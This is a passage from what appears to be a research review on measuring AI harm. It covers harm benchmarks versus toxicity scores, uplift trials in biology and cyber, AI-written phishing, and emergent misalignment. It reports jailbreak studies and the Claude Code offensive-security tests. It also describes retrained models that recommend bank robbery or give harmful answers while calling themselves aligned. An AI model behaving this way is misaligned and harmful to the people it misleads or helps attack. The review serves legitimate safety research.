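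### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on hate

Benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the same harms, because a model that rarely refuses anything will do badly on all of them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore used a multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The test requires several traits, each measured by several methods. Here the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks.

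For each benchmark that covers fraud, the researchers ranked the models by how unsafe their answers to fraud requests were. The fraud rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.842 (convergent). Within a single benchmark, the fraud ranking had an average correlation of 0.813 with the rankings for other categories (discriminant). If the benchmarks really capture fraud, the convergent correlation should be higher, because two measures of the same thing should agree more than measures of different things that share a method.

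| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
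| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories pass, and malware narrowly fails. With only 13 models, margins of less than 0.03 could easily be chance, so the difference between fraud and malware means little. The high figures for fraud and malware in the right-hand column also suggest that the benchmarks mostly measure a general readiness to comply, so that a model that helps with fraud tends to help with everything else.

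The large gap is between the concrete categories and the last three. Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud but quite differently for hate, where the ranking depended more on the benchmark than on the category. The researchers treat the analysis as exploratory, partly because two benchmarks can give the same label to different requests. Still, hate and harassment are close to what a toxicity score measures, and in Inan and colleagues' test, Perspective ranked answers best for violence and hate. A developer can't assume that a harm benchmark makes a toxicity classifier redundant in these categories.

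Results from quite different kinds of test also agree to some extent. After adjusting for models' general ability, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between resistance to jailbreaks and results on AgentHarm, which tests models that carry out tasks with tools. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the requests in the two tests overlap.

### How to test offensiveness against harmful compliance

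None of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's five scorers was a toxicity classifier. Their study shows how well measures of harmful compliance agree with one another, but not whether they measure something other than offensiveness. The same multitrait-multimethod design could test this with offensiveness and usable harmful content as the two traits.

Testing whether offensiveness and harmful content are separate traits would require scoring the same answers with at least two methods for each trait. Offensiveness could be scored by a trained classifier such as Detoxify and an LLM judge instructed to rate rudeness, and harmful content by HarmBench's trained classifier and StrongREJECT's judge. If the traits are separate, the two offensiveness scores should correlate strongly with each other, as should the two harm scores, while a single LLM's ratings for rudeness and harm should correlate only weakly.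 Comparing only Detoxify with StrongREJECT would not be enough, because a low correlation could come from the difference between a small classifier and a large language model.

The answers would have to include both abusive messages and technical help, with separate results for each, because the correlation depends heavily on the mix. Changing one thing at a time, as with the bread recipe, would be even better. Researchers could write a civil and an abusive version of each answer with the same content, then a complete and a useless version in the same tone. The offensiveness scores should change with the tone, and the harm scores with the content.

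LLM judges might well be swayed by tone even when their rubric has no civility rating. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

The analysis should compare individual answers as well as each model's average. A model with weak safeguards may write both more insults and more malware, so the two averages rise together even if no single answer contains both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found pairs of benchmarks on which models' overall scores moved together, but separate traits explained the responses to individual questions better than a single shared trait did.

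*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to comparing toxicity and safety directly. It tested 26 models on 780 adversarial requests and reported both Perspective's toxicity scores and the share of answers judged unsafe, mostly by GPT-4o. One model, DeepMath-Zero, had relatively low toxicity despite a higher unsafe rate. Its unsafe rate ranged from 53% to 94% across five categories: economic crime, violence, copyright, self-harm and sexual crime. This result is consistent with toxicity and safety being separate properties, but it comes from a single model, and a full test would need both measures for each answer.

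### High scores and practical help

A high score for harmful compliance can still overstate how much an answer would help someone. StrongREJECT's judge rates how convincing an answer is, but a convincing answer can be wrong. The bread recipe with the oven at 120 °C is as specific as the correct one, and a judge with little knowledge of baking may rate it as equally convincing.

Breaking a request into parts doesn't remove the problem, because a weighted total gives too much credit to a nearly complete answer when every step has to work. Suppose JADES divided a request for a bread recipe into ingredients (with a weight of 0.4), kneading and rising (0.3) and baking (0.3). An answer with full marks for the first two parts and none for baking would score 0.7. Mu would count it as successful, since its threshold is 0.25, even though the loaf would be raw.

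Researchers at Anthropic found the same weakness in real answers when they examined high-scoring ones by hand for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Many lacked enough context for a person to act on them.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 published jailbreaks on a model with no safeguards, so the jailbreaks could not affect its willingness to answer. Those that had best overcome other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of its answers, and also GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. A jailbreak could therefore look more effective by a count of refusals while making the answers less useful.

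An overall score can hide what kind of help a model gives. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench's overall score and found that it measures more than one property. Some of the benchmark's requests are for copyrighted text, for example. Whether a model reproduces such text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, so a model that memorised fewer song lyrics would look safer.

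Most safety benchmarks also don't distinguish between levels of severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, while only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. StrongREJECT scores have the same limitation, since instructions for writing fake reviews and instructions for making a weapon can both score 0.875.

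A model can get a perfect score on StrongREJECT and still give users little uplift. Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so that other researchers could safely publish their models' answers. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants.

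## 2024 to 2026: measuring what people achieve with a model's help

An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with a language model's help to people who attempt it without. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience running such trials. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six concerned biology, and seven were designed at least partly to estimate how much a model could help an attacker in the worst case.

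### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, such as novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group gets ordinary tools, usually the internet, and the treatment group gets the model as well. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more motivated or skilled, which would make the model look more helpful than it is.

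If success is a matter of yes or no, the estimated uplift and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that succeed, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 22. These data are compatible with a model that does slight harm to people's chances and with one that doubles them. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval shrinks to between about 6 and 14 points.

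If 60% of the treatment group succeed, the uplift is 40 points when 20% of the control group succeed and 2 points when 58% do. A researcher can't work out the control group's success rate from the model's answers, even by checking every fact and scoring every sentence for toxicity, because the control group never sees those answers.

Keeping the control group away from AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI-written material, and that participants can use a chatbot after hours or compare notes with people in other groups. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without a model and 40% succeed with one. If a quarter of the control group secretly use a chatbot, 25% of that group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

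Even a well-run trial supports only a narrow conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating each study as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people don't distinguish how well users do with a model today from how well they might do after a few years of practice.

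### Early trials scored written plans

The early trials mostly tested whether a model helped people plan. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND reported that teams planning a hypothetical biological attack did about equally well with a language model and the internet as with the internet alone. That month, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 involving 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. With the model, the biologists' accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the students' were 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

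In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the internet baseline in OpenAI's trial a great improvement on studies without one. But they point out that making a weapon takes far more than a few hours of looking things up. An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and equipment, and the trial did not test whether a model helps with getting them.

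Anthropic also chose the internet for comparison because it was the most easily accessible alternative. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the treatment group used Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 people each, so one or two gifted participants could have considerably changed the average. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

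Even with a good plan, a beginner may fail to carry out a step that takes one sentence to describe.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five separate tasks that model parts of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

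The control group of 76 could use search engines, textbooks and videos, while a firewall blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous answers, were off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

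The main outcome Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the model group and five in the internet group did so.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% of 77 | 6.6% of 76 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% of 77 | 55.3% of 76 | 0.059 |
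| Cell culture, people with high attendance | 79.7% of 64 | 62.5% of 64 | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this favourable to the models if they had no effect. Chance could explain the difference in the main outcome.

The models may still have helped. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had assumed that far more people would succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

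The difference in success rates is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −9 to 6 by the formula above, which is rough for such small counts. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% success without the models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points. The trial is decent evidence against a gain that large, for these people and these models, but it can't rule out a large ratio between two low success rates.

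The results for cell culture are more worrying for biosecurity. People with access to the models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The six-day lead was statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.02), but the difference in success rates was significant only among those with high attendance. The researchers also compared several outcomes, which makes it more likely that some differences would appear significant by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither 0.02 nor 0.025 meets it.

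Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that the models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the model group succeeded. The models most likely helped beginners modestly, but rarely enough for them to finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the organisation that ran the trial, reaches a similar conclusion.

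The trial left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, since participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. It also lasted only eight weeks. According to a commentary by one of its co-authors, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave a simpler task to employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. The pilot was far too small to estimate the effect with any precision.

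### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many people were surprised that strong models helped novices so little, because the models had outscored experts on written biology tests. One explanation is that the tasks required tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing or watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation.

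Another possibility is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine one decision that people could make entirely on a computer, the choice of genetic components for the cloning task. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people in the model group as having requested the right components, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right components in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 people succeeded.

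If all 56 had started the bench work with a sound plan, their success rate would be 21%, but only 29 had one, and the rate among them was 41%. Many people failed because they lacked practical skill, but many others had already failed because of bad choices at the computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, so the researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

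The wrong advice was presumably as courteous as the right advice. Perspective would probably have scored both close to zero.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak safeguard. This is expert opinion rather than an experimental result, but Hong and colleagues' trial gives it a little support, because more than half of the novices without a model learned cell culture, which people had expected to require personal instruction.

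### The same generation of models on a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems that they could solve without laboratory work. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial used largely the same models but found no significant gain in completing the core tasks. The difference suggests that uplift depends heavily on what people have to do with the model's text.

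The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets where the two groups were compared. The experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. The study was also small, with only 57 participants. Just ten of them, none from a scientific or technical background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks that made up six of the eight task sets. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

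Britain's AI Security Institute found a similarly large effect on written work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that the institute tested the protocols in a laboratory and that, in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. This success seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' result, but the tasks may have differed in difficulty, and some novices who succeeded with a model might have succeeded without one.

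Poor manual skill doesn't hinder computer attacks, because the whole task happens on a screen. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for the AI Security Institute in which 157 people received practice targets to break into between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of them had access to AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

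Most of the gains in completing a whole attack were not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, novices gained 18 percentage points and technically trained people gained 5. These figures are uncertain, but they fit what we would expect if trained people could already do much of what the models offered. Novices gained most on the first questions, so the models may have helped mainly by getting them started.

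Newer software made the result look dated within a few months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer, on the same challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it needed no knowledge of computer security and did little more than restart stuck processes.

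Sperisen and colleagues did not run a new control group, but almost nobody in the old one had completed the harder challenges. If anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete them, the uplift on these challenges is close to 100 points for most people. Real targets may be harder, because the practice systems had no defenders to notice an attack and respond, and real defenders can use AI too.

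### Phishing depends on a convincing tone

Fraud is the clearest case in which courtesy can contribute to the harm. Like the payment-fraud email, a phishing email has to be polite enough for its recipient to trust the link in it. A toxicity filter that pushes a model towards pleasant, professional prose may even make its phishing emails more usable.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person, on real recipients. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email, and counted how many people in each group clicked the link.

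| Source of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control group) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and editing | 56% |

If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people. The 42-point gap between the automated emails and the control group would then have an interval from roughly 19 to 65 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tie between AI and human experts is much less certain, because either could be better by more than 20 points.

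The uplift depends on what the criminal would have done otherwise. Someone who would have sent the ordinary email gains about 42 percentage points in click rate. An expert gains nothing in click rate but does much less work. Suppose an expert can write 20 personalised emails a day and a program can send 2,000. At a 54% click rate, the expert would get about 11 clicks a day and the program 1,080. Trials that measure success on one attempt can miss this danger, because the uplift for a single email would be zero even though the number of victims could rise a hundredfold.

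Recipients found the AI emails' presentation as trustworthy as the experts'. No group received a rude version of the same message, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from tone and how much from personal details. A click also doesn't mean that a password was stolen or a payment made. The models are now two years old, and current ones probably write emails that are at least as persuasive.

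Criminals have used models in this way outside experiments. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams. The bot's operators advertised Claude for its emotional intelligence, and the bot helped users write warm, complimentary, fluent messages to their intended victims.

These messages were meant to keep the victim in the conversation, which is nearly the opposite of toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. Perspective would probably give all of them low scores. The case shows that scammers wanted courteous text, but it doesn't measure uplift, because there is no comparison group of scammers working without the bot.

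### The argument from marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger depends on the setting in which someone uses a model, and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They write that "phishing emails are just regular emails", and that the malicious part is usually the web page or attachment, which the model is never given. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. The same applies to biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary ones about laboratory work.

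If they are right, LLM judges share this limitation with toxicity classifiers, because a judge given both the request and the answer is still not given the fake payment page.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend assessing marginal risk, the additional risk from releasing a model compared with existing models and other technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for models that anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which work for phishing too:

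1. Specify the threat: a criminal uses a model to send personalised emails.
2. Establish the risk that exists without the model: criminals already write such emails by hand.
3. Establish the existing defences: scanners and blocklists stop many of them.
4. Show the additional risk: the 2024 trial suggests a better click rate for unskilled criminals and lower costs for skilled ones.
5. Ask how hard the additional risk is to defend against: a scanner that checks links works whoever wrote the email, but the number of emails may rise.
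6. State the uncertainty: about 25 people saw each kind of email, and none of them lost money.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws but substantial for fake intimate images of real people.

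One reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of the points it responds to but argues that some safety measures belong in the model. The trials partly support both sides. In Aguirre and colleagues' study, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts, so the models' safeguards slowed them down. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. The value of a safeguard that slows people down without stopping them depends on how easily they give up.

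A second reply is that the null results are easy to overgeneralize. Hong and colleagues tested novices with models from mid-2025. An expert can ask better questions, can spot wrong answers and already has the practical skills, so a model may remove the only obstacle left. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that for these reasons people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices. But trained people gained less than novices on the easiest of Aguirre and colleagues' attacks. The relative benefit probably depends on whether the model supplies what trained people already know.

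There is little evidence about experts in a laboratory. According to the METR commentary, such trials are harder to run because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. In a written planning exercise reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates did significantly better with a model than with the internet alone, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

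According to the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic judged in its September 2026 misuse report that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but called the evidence about its current models uncertain. A model's marginal risk also depends on which other models people can use. Once a capable model is freely available, another of equal ability adds little risk, even though both may be far more dangerous than anything that existed in 2024.

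### What toxicity adds to an estimate of uplift

Evidence should change an estimate only if it is more likely when the estimate is right than when it is wrong. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{high uplift} \mid \text{low score})}{P(\text{low uplift} \mid \text{low score})} = \frac{P(\text{high uplift})}{P(\text{low uplift})} \times \frac{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{high uplift})}{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{low uplift})}$$

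Suppose a quarter of a model's answers to technical requests give high uplift, so the odds of high uplift are 1 to 3. If 99% of the high-uplift answers and 99% of the others have low toxicity scores, the odds are still 1 to 3 among the answers with low scores. A low toxicity score is therefore not evidence of either high or low uplift. These figures are invented, but modern chatbots rarely write toxic answers to ordinary technical questions.

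The fraction can differ from 1 for other requests. If someone wants a message that humiliates a classmate, a low toxicity score is some evidence that the answer won't serve the purpose. If someone wants a scam email, a low score is weak evidence that the answer will serve it. But the score also adds very little in that case, because nearly all competent emails are civil, whether they come from a scammer or a bank.

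## 2024 to 2026: whether training links offensive language to dangerous compliance

A single answer's toxicity score is poor evidence of how much that answer would help a criminal. But developers usually want to know about the whole model, and training might make a model both politer and less willing to help with harm. If so, a falling toxicity rate would be indirect evidence that the model complies with harmful requests less often.

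Preference training could link offensive language to dangerous compliance. Raters who compare answers for harmlessness tend to mark down both insults and working scams, so training on their rankings discourages both. GPT-4's results fit this account, since its rates of toxicity and harmful compliance fell together. But training can fail to create the link if few of the prompts raters see are dangerous, or if their instructions put helpfulness first, as they did for InstructGPT.

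### Bad code, bad advice and bank robbery

Training that makes models worse provides better evidence for a shared cause. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, so the flaws alone can't explain it.

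In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one of 44 test prompts, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Rewarding another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers also produced misalignment, so a model can become misaligned without examples of bad text to copy.

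Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The training text didn't have to be offensive to have this effect, and a toxicity filter would probably pass insecure code and calmly worded bad health advice.

### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful training, strengthened each in turn while the original GPT-4o was writing, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. Weakening these ten features in the retrained models reduced their misalignment.

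The researchers called one of the most powerful features the "toxic persona", because the texts that activated it most were usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in their main comparison from the aligned ones. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters more likely to give it, along with their other habits.

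The effects of corrective training also extended beyond its subject. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Later work partly supports this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different bad data sets developed the same internal representation of misalignment. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko,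 2026) found that some retrained models wrote harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, which is odd if the model has simply adopted a villain's character.

The name "toxic persona" makes the feature seem more closely linked to toxicity scores than it is. Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge to score misalignment based on malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, not rudeness. Three of the four most powerful features concerned sarcasm, which Perspective often scored low in the television news study. Strengthening the toxic persona also increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, so a model in this state may remain accurate.

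A model that suggests robbing a bank to someone who asked for money-making ideas isn't complying with a harmful request, because the person didn't ask for anything forbidden. The suggestion is hardly dangerous assistance either, since it contains no usable help. A stronger test would measure abusive language and compliance with dangerous requests in the same models.

### Abuse and dangerous content in 104 retrained models

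In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful data sets, producing 104 retrained models, and used two LLM judges to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour. The prompts for dangerous content came from benchmarks such as StrongREJECT and HarmBench. A separate category covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The researchers left out test prompts on the subject of the training data, so that they measured only behaviour that had spread to other subjects.

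If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before the training and $r'$ after it, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, is a shift of 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. These are the average shifts over the 13 data sets:

| Model | Abusive content | Dangerous content | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
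| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.162 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The correlation between the first two columns is 0.98, or 0.92 without Ministral, the most extreme model. Training on harmless versions of the same data changed all three behaviours very little on average. Domingues and colleagues also found that one shared component explained 77.5% of the variation in the eight behaviours. This is the best evidence that offensive language and harmful compliance can have a common cause.

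The CBRN column also has a correlation of 0.99 with the abuse column, but its shifts are much smaller. The average shift across all the retrained models was 0.213 for abuse, 0.175 for dangerous content and 0.042 for CBRN. A developer who knew only the rise in abuse could guess that the other two had risen, but not by how much. The CBRN figure is the least certain, because the judges' agreement with a human annotator in this category was only about 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance.

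Before the harmful training, the models' rates of abusive and dangerous content were not clearly linked. Gemma-4-31B had the highest rate of abusive content, 5.4%, but the second-lowest rate of dangerous content, 2.5%. Gemma-3-4B had the highest rate of dangerous content, 10.1%, but an abuse rate of only 0.5%. The correlation across the eight original models is −0.32, but it becomes positive without Gemma-4-31B, so these results don't show whether the two rates normally go together. The strong link is between the changes in the two rates that harmful training caused, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between two ordinary models.

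The same two judges scored both behaviours, which could also inflate the correlation.

### Perspective scores after harmful training

A toxicity classifier detects some of the change in models trained to give false answers. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 false answers to trivia questions and then gave them 150 provocative prompts. The average Perspective toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini.

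These averages are far below the usual threshold of 0.7, even though the researchers counted only the highest-scoring of ten answers to each prompt. The paper prints eight answers as examples of toxic behaviour, most of them plainly bigoted, and none scored above 0.61. The prompts may also have affected the scores, because Perspective scored each prompt and answer together.

A similar experiment, scored by an LLM judge, found a much larger change. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that training three GPT-4.1 models on false trivia raised their average harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on insecure code, it was 0.39. The two studies used different models, prompts and scales, so their figures aren't directly comparable. They are consistent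 with the Perspective results for GPT-3.5, whose toxicity rate rose after each retraining but by far less than its harmful compliance.

### Teaching a model to swear

The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an attempt to test whether teaching a model to swear also makes it malicious, as it should if offensive language and malice always came together. The experimenter had a language model add profanity to factual answers about Wikipedia topics without changing the facts, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 of the rewritten answers.

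The retrained model was crude and less coherent, and an LLM judge rated many of its answers very low for alignment. But when the experimenter read the 75 lowest-rated answers, only about 10 seemed clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. Most of the rest could have come from a person who swears a lot. A comparison model trained on the clean versions gave no malicious answers, so the profanity may have had some effect beyond tone.

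This was a small, informal experiment on one model, and its test questions weren't requests for dangerous help. Its more useful finding may be that the judge kept marking answers down for profanity after the experimenter told it to ignore tone. A judge with this fault would make offensive and harmful behaviour look more closely connected than they are.

### How detoxification works

Detoxification, which means making a model less toxic, raises the opposite question: does a model that stops swearing also lose its ability to help with harm? The way the training works suggests that it needn't. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. For each prompt $x$ there is a non-toxic continuation $y_+$ and a toxic one $y_-$, and training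 minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the function used in the reward model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model's preferences count. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training makes the civil continuation twice as likely and the toxic one a quarter as likely. The expression in brackets rises from 0 to log 8, and the quantity to minimise falls from 0.69 to 0.12.

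A data set made for detoxification has no pair in which a refusal is preferred to a polite, workable plan for fraud, so training on it does not directly make the model less likely to produce such a plan.

Lee and colleagues used 24,576 pairs to detoxify GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Its average Perspective score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Its parameters barely changed, though. The components that promoted toxic words were still there, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. After "You are such a piece of", for example, an obscenity dropped from the most likely next word to the third most likely, behind "work" and "art".

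*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) corrected part of this account. It examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the toxic components explained only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes in activity throughout the network, some of which strengthened components that opposed toxic words. The training still changed the models' parameters very little.

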